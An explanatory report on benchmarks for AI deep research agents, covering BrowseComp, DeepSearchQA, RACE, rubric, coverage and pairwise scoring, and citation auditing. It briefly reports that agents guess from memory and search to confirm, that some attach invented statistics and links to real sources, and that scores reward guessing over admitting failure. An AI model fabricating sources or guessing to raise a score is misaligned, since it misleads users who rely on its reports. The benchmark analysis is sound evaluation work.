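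That question is an example from BrowseComp, the best-known test of this kind, which OpenAI published in April 2025.

### How BrowseComp's questions were made

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects such as science, history, politics and entertainment. OpenAI hired people it called trainers to write them by working backwards from a fact, such as a person, an event or a paper. The trainer picked several features of that fact. Each feature fits many other things, but together they should fit only the starting fact.

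The trainers then checked that the question was hard. They ran five simple searches to make sure the answer wasn't on the first page of results. They also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep research failed to solve it, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). The question was also supposed to be too hard for a second person to solve within ten minutes.

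Working backwards can produce a question with more than one correct answer, because the trainer knows that the intended answer fits every clue but hasn't checked all the alternatives. *LiveBrowseComp*, whose questions follow the same pattern, reduces this risk by having several language models propose other answers, which people then check.

### The human baseline

OpenAI had trainers try 1,255 of the questions, but never ones they had written themselves. They could search the web but not use AI assistants, and they could give up after two hours. They gave up on 888 questions (70.8%) and answered 367 (29.2%). Of those answers, 317 (86.4%) matched the key, so the trainers got about 25% of the questions they tried right.

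A later test had a similar result. The LiveBrowseComp team gave BrowseComp questions to a new group of annotators, who could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the questions. The team also screened its question writers with ten BrowseComp questions each, and two correct answers were enough to pass.

People do worse with less time. For *K-BrowseComp*, four native Korean speakers had 30 minutes for each of 60 questions about Korea. They got 9 right and 7 wrong, and had no answer for the other 44. GPT-5.5 got 26 of the same questions right.

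These people don't represent domain experts. The trainers were generalists who took questions on any subject, whereas a film historian asked about a forgotten television series would know which archive to search. An advanced degree in another field doesn't solve this problem. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) used six evaluators with a master's degree or doctorate, but all of them had a background in language models. The people in these tests also worked without the colleagues or paid databases that a professional would have.

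The choice of questions also lowers the human score, since the trainers were meant to keep only questions that another person couldn't solve quickly. The baseline does support the narrower claim that an agent scoring 90% finds obscure facts far more often than a persistent generalist does in two hours.

### GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam

GAIA, a set of 466 questions from 2023, has a much higher human baseline. Answering the questions requires browsing, calculation and sometimes working with a file or an image. Bosse and colleagues point out that even at the hardest of the three levels, people solve around 90% of the tasks in about 20 minutes. They add that many of the tasks are contrived because they were designed so that crowd workers could be confident of the answers.

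People score about 90% on GAIA and 25% on BrowseComp mostly because of how the questions were chosen. GAIA selected for questions that people could answer reliably, and BrowseComp selected for ones that people couldn't answer quickly. Neither score measures people's general research ability, so an agent that beats one of them isn't necessarily better than people at research.

Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, consists of about 2,500 very hard academic questions written by specialists from around the world. Nobody is an expert in all its subjects, so no one person could provide a meaningful human score. It mainly tests knowledge and reasoning, so an agent's score is weak evidence of how well the agent searches. According to figures R&D World (2026) compiled from the model makers' documents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them, and the stronger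 Claude Mythos 5 gained only 5.5 points from tools.

### Tests that need a complete list

Many real requests, such as finding every clinical trial of a certain kind of vaccine, have more than one answer. An agent then has to decide when to stop searching, which means judging whether any answers remain to be found. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 900 tasks in 17 fields. One task is to list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023. Three reviewers independently researched each answer before the team finalised the answer key.

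The main score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the returned items that are right, and recall is the share of the true items that the agent found. Suppose the true list has 20 items and the agent returns 18, of which 15 are right:

$$P = \frac{15}{18} \approx 0.83, \qquad R = \frac{15}{20} = 0.75, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.79.$$

Padding the list with guesses doesn't help much. If the agent listed 60 items, including all 20 correct ones, recall would rise to 1, but precision would fall to 0.33 and F1 to 0.50.

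Gupta and colleagues also report how often the list is exactly right, and both lists above would fail that test. This measure can rank systems differently from F1. GPT-5 at high effort got the exact list more often than Gemini 3 Pro (59.4% against 56.6%) but had a lower F1 (73.2 against 76.9). GPT-5 may therefore suit a user who feeds the list straight into other software, and Gemini may suit one who will check it first.

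*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. Each of its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, requires a table of facts about many items, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is correct. Of the more than ten systems tested, most almost never succeeded, and the best succeeded 5% of the time. An agent can score this low even if it gets nearly every cell right. If it gets each cell right 97% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 100-cell table without a mistake in only about 5% of attempts.

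Scores for single cells are much higher. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, reported a cell-level F1 of 84.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search engine. Comparing this with the 5% can't show progress, because the 5% is not a cell-level score.

WANDR, a newer test from Perplexity, has 500 data-collection tasks and also requires evidence for the items collected. The scorer reopens the cited pages to check them. gmagazine reports that the best scores at launch were 0.363 on a lenient F1 and 0.133 on a strict one. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a "relaxed score" of 82.1% for that model, up from 68.7% for Fable 5.1. The relaxed score may not be the same as the lenient F1, so only the two Claude scores can be safely compared.

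### Scores up to late 2026

OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5% when BrowseComp came out, and OpenAI acknowledged that its training had included data meant to make it good at such questions. Since then the best systems have answered most of the rest:

| Date | System | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 51.5 | – |
| Dec 2025 | Google's research agent | 59.2 | 46.4 |
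| Apr 2026 | Google's research agent | 85.9 | – |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0 | 64.5 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3 | – |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | 57.2 |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2 |

Google's score rose almost 27 points in four months, probably more because of the new model than the research product around it, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gets the same score when used as a general model.

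On DeepSearchQA, Google's agent went from 66.1% to 93.3% over the same period, but the two figures may use different metrics. The 66.1% is the share of lists the December agent got exactly right, and the same agent's F1 score was 81.9. If the 93.3% is an F1 score, the gain is about 11 points instead of 27.

BrowseComp can no longer separate the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 91.5% for the model of that name, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,266 questions, a score near 91% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. Some of the questions that every model fails may also have incorrect answers in the answer key.

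### Why the same model gets different scores

The number of agents is one reason. Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 88.5% as a team, a bigger gap than the one between the three leading models above. How the harness handles a full context window also matters. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, compared four ways of handling it on deep search tests. Using a lead agent with specialised helpers worked best, followed in order by discarding the whole history, keeping only the first and last steps, and summarising. The ranking closely followed how many steps the agent took with each method.

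LiveBrowseComp ran 11 models in one shared harness with the same tools, a limit of 250 steps and no such memory management. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.0% in this setup, 19 points below its usual published figure. The shared-harness score is fairer for comparing models, but the published figure is closer to what a customer can get from a well-built product.

Effort settings also make scores harder to compare. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, while Anthropic reports scores at the highest effort available. OpenAI also warns that its research environment may give slightly different results from ChatGPT. Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam is 65.0% in OpenAI's table and 65.6% in Anthropic's.

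A missing tool can also look like a lack of skill. On a DeepSearchQA task about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, reported that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped. Google's agent came across the same data, went on to other sources and got part of the answer.

Some scores count a task as solved if any one of several attempts is correct. On 200 of the DeepSearchQA tasks, Google's agent returned the exact list for 67.2% of tasks with one attempt and 85.7% with eight. The second figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the eight lists is right.

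### FutureSearch's messier tasks

The tasks in FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench are closer to an analyst's work, but their answers are still short enough to score against a key. Some require finding the original source of a claim or deriving a number that nobody has published, such as how many accounts of titled players chess.com closed in 2024. Others require compiling a list, which can take a person hours or days.

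One kind of task is to estimate the probability that a claim is true. If the analysts' estimate is $h$ and the agent's is $a$, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|a - h|}{\max(h,\, 1-h)}.$$

For example, if the analysts say 10% and the agent says 30%, the agent scores $1 - 0.2/0.9 \approx 0.78$. This rewards an agent for weighing evidence as the analysts did. Bosse and colleagues concede that an agent with better judgement than theirs would lose points.

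Because of such subjective answer keys, possible errors and the use of LLM judges, they estimate that even a perfect agent would score only about 0.8. They believe a smart generalist with ample time would reach this limit, which they call the noise ceiling. The estimate is their "rough sense" and does not come from giving people the test. If it is right, GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.27, scored 0.53 below such a generalist, and o3, at 0.51, had closed 45% of that gap.

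Progress since then has been slower than on BrowseComp. By June 2026 the benchmark had grown to 169 tasks, and the best score FutureSearch listed was 0.553, for Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort, compared with 0.452 for o3. If the ceiling is still 0.8, the best model had closed less than a third of the gap between o3's score and that ceiling.

There are several possible reasons. FutureSearch uses a simple ReAct loop, short prompts and frozen pages, any of which could lower a strong model's score. The list also leaves out models released since June, and the ceiling on the new tasks could be lower than 0.8. But it is at least as plausible that agents have improved less at judging sources and compiling open-ended lists than at finding a single hidden fact.

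More computation didn't reliably raise scores. Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.514 at low effort to 0.553 at high effort, but GPT-5's fell from 0.496 to 0.481. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.498 at low effort for 10 cents a task, about 90% of the best score for a fifth of the price.

### What a correct answer leaves out

A correct short answer doesn't prove that the agent found it by research. LiveBrowseComp removed every document that supported the right answer from a fixed collection and let six models search what was left. On average, the models answered 6.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. More than half of the agents' queries started from ideas in their own reasoning, not from anything they had read. LiveBrowseComp concludes that agents often guess from memory and search to confirm the guess. The experiment is not entirely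 fair to the agents, since dropping a guess that no source supports can be good research practice. But when ordinary searches returned a supporting document, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

These tests also spare the agent much of the thinking a researcher would have to do. DeepSearchQA was screened to remove ambiguous questions, and many of the remaining ones name the source to use, so the agent rarely has to choose between conflicting figures from two statistical offices. On the Japan question, it would have to choose a population projection and defend the choice. It would also have to decide whether people living alone deserve their own section, which a question with a short answer can't test.

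Most of these scores are also the same for a wrong answer as for an admission of failure, so an agent can raise its score by guessing. In a market report, however, an invented figure for 2050 does more harm than a statement that no figure was found.

Skill at finding facts doesn't guarantee a good report. Between Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST-30B, the one with the higher BrowseComp score writes weaker reports.

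## Scoring a long report

The Japan question has no answer key, so graders must compare a report on it with something else. Benchmark developers have used four kinds of comparison: a report by another agent, a list of weighted requirements, a map of the knowledge a report could cover, and the reports of rival agents. An LLM judge scores the reports in all four methods, but the methods can rank the same agents differently.

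### Comparing with a reference report

DeepResearch Bench uses a method called RACE, short for Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation. Du and colleagues chose four headings for every task: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. For each task, the LLM judge sets the weight of each heading and writes detailed criteria under it. It then scores the agent's report alongside a reference report, as in QUEST's training. If the agent's weighted total is $T$ and the reference report's is $R$, the final score is

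$$S = \frac{T}{T+R}.$$

Suppose the weights for the Japan question are 35% for insight, 30% for comprehensiveness, 20% for instruction following and 15% for readability. The agent's report gets 8 out of 10 for instruction following and 7 for everything else, for a weighted average of 7.2. The reference report gets 7 for instruction following and 8 for everything else, for a weighted average of 7.8. The agent's score is $7.2/(7.2 + 7.8) = 0.48$, or 48 on the leaderboard.

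Du and colleagues added the reference report because, in early trials, the judge gave almost every report a high score when it read one at a time. But the resulting score shows only how two reports compare, so two equally bad reports would each get 50. A score of 48 means that the agent earned 92% as many points as the reference, and a score of 55 means about 122%. Scores also bunch together at the top. If the reference report keeps its 7.8, even a perfect 10 scores only 56.

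All the reference reports came from Google's Deep Research product, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. A score of 50 therefore means a report is as good as an early commercial agent's, not a human expert's. The benchmark still used these reports in September 2026, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. On the official leaderboard that month, the same Google product scored 49.98, as expected for an agent compared with its own work. The highest score was 55.99, for ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 product, but it doesn't show that the system writes as well as a human analyst.

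In May 2026, Du and colleagues also changed the judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 because Google was about to retire the older model. The scores of the four agents in the original study rose by 0.8 to 1.1 points, and their order stayed the same. This shift is larger than many of the gaps between competing systems, so RACE scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge.

RACE also relies on language models at every stage. In the original study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and scored the reports, and the agent that wrote the reference reports ran on the same model. If the judge's criteria for the Japan question leave out people who live alone, a report that covers them well may gain little from it.

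### Adding up weighted criteria

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, criticise this reliance on models as circular. They had people write all 2,593 criteria for the 101 tasks in their own benchmark. For each task, one person drafted the question and criteria, a second worked with the first until both were satisfied, and a third made final corrections. This took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per task. Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong technical background who knows the subject, not a specialist in it.

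Every criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Positive weights are for things a report should contain and negative ones are for mistakes. A weight of 4 or 5 in either direction marks the criterion as essential. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the report fits its description, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The bottom of the fraction is the highest total a report can get.

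A short rubric for the Japan question could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Gives official head-counts for 2020 to 2050 | +5 |
| Estimates spending in all four categories | +5 |
| States the assumptions behind the 2050 estimate | +4 |
| Compares people in their sixties with people over 80 | +3 |
| Discusses differences between regions | +3 |
| Quotes spending figures without naming a source | −4 |

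A report that does everything except discuss regions scores $17/20 = 85\%$ if it names its sources. If it doesn't name them, the penalty lowers the score to $13/20 = 65\%$. Real rubrics average 26 criteria per task, so one mistake lowers the score less. If the positive weights added up to 80, the same penalty would lower the score by 5 percentage points instead of 20.

Sharma and colleagues also have a yes-or-no version of the scoring, which counts "partly" as "no". It is stricter about things a report should contain and more lenient about mistakes. For example, if only some of the figures lack a source, the report loses 2 points and scores 75% when partial verdicts count. In the yes-or-no version, the penalty disappears and the score returns to 85%.

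In the original test, Google's agent met 61.5% of the weighted criteria on the yes-or-no version, OpenAI's met 59.7% and Perplexity's met 48.7%. With partial credit, the scores were 67.7%, 66.4% and 56.6%. The agents did worst on requirements that a question implies but doesn't state. For the Japan question, one might be to state whether a forecast for 2050 is in today's prices. The agents also did worse on questions with several dependent steps. Scores fell only about 3 to 6 points from the simplest questions to the most complex, though Sharma and colleagues call these drops sharp.

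The main advantage of a rubric is that a developer can see which criteria a report failed. The total score is less informative, because 60% could mean that the report lacks essential material or only some useful extras. A fixed rubric can also undervalue a good report that takes an unexpected approach. If the criteria require three demand scenarios, a report that instead divides older people into customer groups will lose points even if a retailer would find it more useful.

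### Measuring breadth and depth

*DRBench Pro* (Huang et al., October 2026) measures how much relevant knowledge a report covers and how that knowledge is distributed. The benchmark was built from 48 Wikipedia topics, such as Grameen Bank and the Cavendish Laboratory, by following links to related topics up to three steps away to form a tree for each starting topic. Each of the 144 test cases uses ten main branches of a tree. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a broad research question for each case and turned each link in those branches into a scoring criterion, for a total of 44,102. The agents see only the question.

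Counting the criteria a report meets would hide whether it covers many branches thinly or a few thoroughly. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate breadth and depth separately, working from the ends of the branches back to the starting topic. Let $x(v)$ be 1 if the report covers the link that leads to topic $v$, and 0 if it doesn't. At the end of a branch, breadth and depth both equal $x(v)$. Elsewhere, breadth is

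$$B(v) = 0.6\,x(v) + 0.4\,b(v),$$

where $b(v)$ is the average breadth of the topics one step further out. Depth is

$$D(v) = 0.25\,x(v) + 0.75\,d(v)\,\bigl[0.75 + 0.25\,x(v)\bigr],$$

where $d(v)$ is a weighted average of the depths one step further out. The deepest topic gets the most weight, the next gets half as much, and so on. The square bracket reduces the credit for details if the report leaves out the link that connects them to the main subject.

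A report's overall breadth, $B$, is the unweighted average over the main branches, and its overall depth, $D$, is a weighted average over them. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{BD}$, so a report can't make up for very low breadth with high depth alone.

A simple tree for the Japan question might have only two branches, housing and transport, each with one main fact and two details that depend on it. Report A covers all three housing facts but only one transport detail. Report B covers the main fact and one detail on each branch. Each report covers four of the six facts.

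In report A, housing gets 1 for both breadth and depth. Transport gets a breadth of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. The weighted average depth of its two details is $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$, so its depth is $0.75 \times 0.67 \times 0.75 \approx 0.38$. The report's breadth is then $(1+0.2)/2 = 0.6$ and its depth is $(1 + 0.5 \times 0.38)/1.5 \approx 0.79$. The same steps for report B give a higher overall score:

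| Report | Facts covered | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, mostly housing | 4 of 6 | 60% | 79% | 69% |
| B, evenly divided | 4 of 6 | 80% | 75% | 77% |

The constants in these formulas are the researchers' own choices, but other plausible values hardly changed the ranking of agents. These are the results for six of the 16 agents in the test, with the average length of their reports:

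| Agent | Breadth | Depth | Overall | Words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 57.04 | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 50.98 | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.77 | 54.32 | 49.45 | 5,298 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.13 | 53.96 | 47.80 | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.00 | 54.08 | 46.06 | 8,987 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.65 | 49.44 | 45.50 | 1,523 |

The overall column looks slightly wrong at first. For Claude Opus 5, $\sqrt{53.09 \times 61.91}$ is 57.33, not 57.04. The difference arises because Huang and colleagues calculate the geometric mean for each case and then average the 144 results. Suppose a report has a breadth of 36 and a depth of 64 in one case, and another has the reverse in a second case. Each gets $\sqrt{36 \times 64} = 48$, so the average is 48. If someone averaged the columns first, both would be 50, and so would the overall score. In general,

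$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\sqrt{B_c D_c} \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar{B}\,\bar{D}},$$

where $\bar{B}$ and $\bar{D}$ are the averages over all $n$ cases. The two sides are equal only if the ratio of breadth to depth is the same in every case. Calculating case by case is the better choice because a reader receives one report at a time. A shallow report on one topic doesn't become more useful because the agent wrote a deep one on another.

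Claude Opus 5 came first in 23 of the 24 subject areas, but another Claude model built the test, which may explain part of its lead. Huang and colleagues checked this by having Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model, rebuild ten of the cases. Claude's lead over Grok on these cases shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Claude still had the highest average, but ten cases are too few to show how much of its original lead was due to the builder.

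Longer reports do not always score higher. Grok outscored Perplexity's agent with reports about a fifth as long. But when Huang and colleagues told seven models in their own research harness to write about 1,200 words, the order of the top three changed. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by almost half, and it fell from first to second as its score dropped from 49.1 to 43.3.

The larger limitation is that the test covers only facts that Wikipedia connects to a topic. About 80% of the criteria concern links three steps from the starting topic, and a sensible writer might leave many of them out.

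### Comparing reports in pairs

*CompareDR* (Wu et al., November 2026) compared nine systems directly with each other. The 40 tasks came from DeepResearch Bench, ResearchRubrics and *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), which derives its criteria from articles by experts. Each system wrote one report per task, which made 360 reports and 1,440 pairs of reports on the same task.

The judge first checks each report separately against requirements, such as stating which population a spending estimate covers. It then compares the reports in each pair on qualities such as reasoning, and chooses one of five verdicts from "clearly worse" to "clearly better". These verdicts are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The judge compares every pair twice, in opposite orders, because the order can affect its choice. If a claim could change the outcome, another model checks it against the cited pages.

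Each report faces eight others, so a statistical model has to combine the verdicts. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each report a strength $\theta$ and predicts the chance that report A beats report B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}.$$

A lead of 1.1 in strength, for example, means that A should win about three comparisons out of four. The version in CompareDR also allows for ties and distinguishes narrow wins from clear ones. The total score is then

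$$0.3\,Q + 0.3\,E + 0.2\,I + 0.2\,L,$$

where $Q$ is responsiveness to the question, $E$ is evidence, $I$ is insight and $L$ is readability. Insight is the average of a score for reasoning and one for synthesis, which covers how well the report combines its findings into an answer.

Wu and colleagues use two reports on Japan as an illustration, one with three demand scenarios and one with customer groups. Suppose the judge finds the scenario report clearly better on reasoning (100 points) and slightly worse on synthesis (25 points). With only these two reports, its insight score would be 62.5 and the other report's would be 37.5. If they were equal on everything else, the scenario report would lead by $0.2 \times 25 = 5$ points overall. The customer-group report could tie by scoring 25 points higher on readability.

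This is the most recent ranking of complete deep research products among the four benchmarks:

| System and model | Total | Responsiveness | Evidence | Reasoning | Synthesis | Readability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 83.08 | 93.07 | 86.09 | 74.83 | 73.74 | 72.35 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch (LongCat) | 82.62 | 93.59 | 83.60 | 82.64 | 78.79 | 66.61 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 78.86 | 90.88 | 76.55 | 70.19 | 67.04 | 74.52 |
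| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 66.93 | 86.74 | 69.58 | 52.03 | 57.61 | 45.33 |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax M3) | 64.46 | 84.41 | 60.85 | 47.33 | 46.19 | 57.63 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 58.96 | 78.86 | 59.11 | 36.35 | 46.75 | 46.30 |
| DuMate Deep Research (undisclosed) | 56.06 | 82.92 | 50.24 | 35.08 | 37.93 | 44.05 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 51.22 | 81.25 | 46.11 | 35.51 | 27.73 | 33.42 |
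| Qwen Deep Research (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 38.45 | 70.18 | 39.60 | 16.05 | 14.22 | 12.44 |

ChatGPT's lead of 0.46 points over LongCat depends on the weights. If insight counted for 30% and readability for 10%, LongCat would lead 84.0 to 83.3. The gap between these two and Claude is much larger and would remain after any similar change.

LongCat's score needs particular caution because several of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes LongCat, and because the result depends heavily on which LongCat reports they used. In an earlier table of seven systems that Wu and colleagues used to test their method, LongCat scored only 68.77, with 32.99 for readability. The other systems' totals were within about 1.4 points of those in the main table. Wu and colleagues warn that the two sets of reports aren't interchangeable, and the figures don't show which set is closer to what LongCat normally produces.

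The choice of judge can also affect the ranking. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model ranked four of the systems in the same order on 20 tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked LongCat first instead of third.

Comparing in pairs also takes a lot of computation. Nine systems make 36 pairs per task, and twenty would make 190. The recorded part of the evaluation used 688 million tokens, not counting the writing of the reports. Wu and colleagues simulated comparing a new system with just two of the existing ones on each task. With seven systems, this cut the extra token use by 64% and changed the new system's score by an average of only 0.3 points.

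Deep Research Arena's *Leaderboard* uses a simpler form of pairwise comparison, with Elo ratings for 15 models based on 1,303 matches. Claude Opus 4.6 is first with 1205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is second with 1192. A 13-point lead means Claude should win about 52% of matches between the two, so they are practically level. Gemini won a larger share of its matches (66% against 61%), but Elo ratings also depend on the strength of a model's opponents.

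### How the ranking changes

The LongCat team ran their own system and three commercial products on several benchmarks in September 2026. Their results for RACE and ResearchRubrics are below, next to those from the other two benchmarks. The DRBench Pro column is for models with built-in search (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro), not for the research products:

| System | RACE | ResearchRubrics | DRBench Pro | CompareDR |
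|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 79.83 | not tested | 82.62 |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 | 74.21 | 47.80 | 83.08 |
| Claude | 53.43 | 72.91 | 57.04 | 66.93 |
| Gemini | 50.21 | 64.92 | 45.50 | 51.22 |

Claude is behind ChatGPT in three columns and more than 9 points ahead in the fourth, DRBench Pro. The most likely reason is that DRBench Pro gives credit only for coverage, while Claude's lowest scores in CompareDR were for readability and reasoning. A dense report with many facts would do well on DRBench Pro and badly on CompareDR. The different search setup and Claude's role in building DRBench Pro may also have contributed. On *DeepResearch Bench II*, Claude's product beat ChatGPT's by about a point.

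The size of the gaps changes too. Claude is 1.5 points behind ChatGPT on RACE but 16 points behind in CompareDR. Some of this difference comes from the RACE formula, which squeezes scores together, and some may come from ChatGPT's move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 between the two tests.

LongCat and ChatGPT score too close together on RACE and CompareDR to say which is better. LongCat has a clearer lead on ResearchRubrics, but LongCat's makers ran that comparison, and not every system has scores for all 101 tasks. Gemini ranks last of these four on every benchmark that includes it. However, the product tests used the fast Gemini 3.7 Flash model, so the result doesn't apply to Deep Research Max, Google's more powerful agent for developers.

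Even two measures of coverage can rank agents differently. OpenAI's o3 agent scored higher than Perplexity's on DRBench Pro, but Perplexity's agent led by 28.3 to 23.4 on an earlier coverage test that Huang and colleagues cite. The two tests use different questions and criteria, and possibly different versions of the agents.

### Which method to use

A retailer choosing among a few deep research products should compare their reports in pairs, because it needs to know which product is most useful to its own staff. With three products and ten questions, there are 30 pairs. The staff who will use the reports can judge them without knowing which product produced which report. They should first check that each report meets a few essential requirements, because the better of two reports can still be bad.

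Weighted criteria are better for a developer who wants to find out what an agent does wrong, because each failed criterion points to something specific to fix. The score also doesn't depend on which competitors are in the test. Penalties are useful for mistakes that would make a report unusable, such as an invented market figure.

Comparing old and new reports directly helps show whether a small change has improved an agent. Wu and colleagues had a model improve 40 reports, and people confirmed the improvements. Their combined method recognised 32 of the improvements, while RACE recognised 12. The combined method was no better than RACE at recognising reports that had become worse, catching only 19 of 40. These figures may be too high, because the researchers set each method's threshold for a tie on the same examples.

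Structured coverage suits literature reviews and background briefings, where leaving out an important subject is the most serious failure. A company can build its own small tree of the subjects its analysts would expect to see. Unless every agent has the same length limit, the scores may partly reflect how much each one wrote.

RACE is most useful to a developer who wants to compare a new agent with many published systems at moderate cost, because each report needs only one comparison and the leaderboard already has scores for other agents. The developer has to use the same judge and reference reports as the leaderboard, and should treat a difference of less than a point as a tie.

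## Finding false claims, bad citations and omissions

A report can score well overall and still get its facts wrong. TrajectoryKit, an open-source research agent, ranked third on DeepResearch Bench's open-source leaderboard in 2026. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked its reports on 20 of the benchmark's questions. Of the statements that needed a citation, only 7.1% had one that supported them. The agent often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. RACE, the scoring method behind the ranking, can't detect this because its judge doesn't open the cited pages.

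To find such errors, an auditor splits the report into claims, matches each claim to its citation, and opens the cited page to check whether it supports the claim. The auditor then judges the source itself and looks for what the report leaves out.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a report on the Japan question says that older people's spending on food will hold steady until 2050, and cites a page. This could mislead a reader in four ways:

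| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The page never existed | Open the link |
| Real source, no support | The page covers one recent year and has no forecast | Read the page |
| Support from a wrong source | The page contains the forecast, but uses outdated population projections | Compare other sources |
| Misleading omission | The forecast is sound but excludes people who live alone, and the report doesn't mention this | Compare the report with a list of what the answer needs |

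A citation score usually treats the first two failures alike and gives full marks for the other two. A developer needs to know which failure occurred because the remedies differ. A link checker can catch an invented address, but it won't stop an agent from relying on outdated projections.

### Splitting the report and matching citations

A sentence such as "Older households spend most on food, and this share will grow by 2050" contains a fact and a forecast, which may need different sources. Smaller claims are easier to check, but they can lose their context. Here, "this share" is unclear without the first half of the sentence. The size of a claim also affects the measured error rate. If one of three facts in a sentence is wrong, the error rate for that sentence is 33% when counting facts and 100% when counting sentences.

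Matching claims to citations also takes judgement, because a citation at the end of a paragraph may cover one sentence or all of them. Hirsch and colleagues used a language model to do the matching, following a method from DEER, another benchmark for research reports.

DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.) automates citation checking with a method called FACT. An LLM judge pairs each statement with the URL it cites and merges pairs that give the same fact from the same page. Software then fetches the page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement. DeepResearch Bench reports citation accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement, and effective citations, which is the average number of supported pairs per report.

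If a report on Japan has 50 pairs of statements and cited pages, and the page supports the statement in 40 of them, its citation accuracy is 80% and it has 40 effective citations. A report with 10 pairs, all supported, has 100% accuracy and 10 effective citations. The first report gives the reader more evidence but needs more checking. FACT ignores statements without a citation, so either report could also contain dozens of unsupported claims.

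### Opening the page

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in reports that ten models and agents wrote for DeepResearch Bench. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed the link as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

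For OpenAI's deep research, 10.1% of links failed and 3.5% were apparently invented. For Google's product with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18.5% failed and 13.3% were apparently invented. Google's reports averaged 113 links, so about 15 per report were apparently invented. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). However, nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's product, and OpenAI's product had a lower rate than the average for ordinary search. The higher rate therefore describes one product in 2025, not deep research agents in general.

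Link checking takes so little computation that it can be built into an agent. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of broken links fell from between 5% and 16% to less than 1%, although they also report a rate of 1.8% for GPT-5.1's invented links. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

### Judging whether the page supports the claim

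A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, had an LLM judge give each claim and source a score of 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They published the average score and the share with full support for four products on 100 questions. The average equals the share with full support minus the share with none, so the other two shares follow:

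| Product | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's product had the most citations that fully supported their claims and also the most that gave no support. Gemini's citations often gave only partial support but seldom gave none. Some of the researchers worked for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and the team tuned the judge on Qwen's reports, so Qwen's good result needs independent confirmation.

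Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compare each statement with every source the report lists, including those it doesn't cite for that statement. Here is a small invented example:

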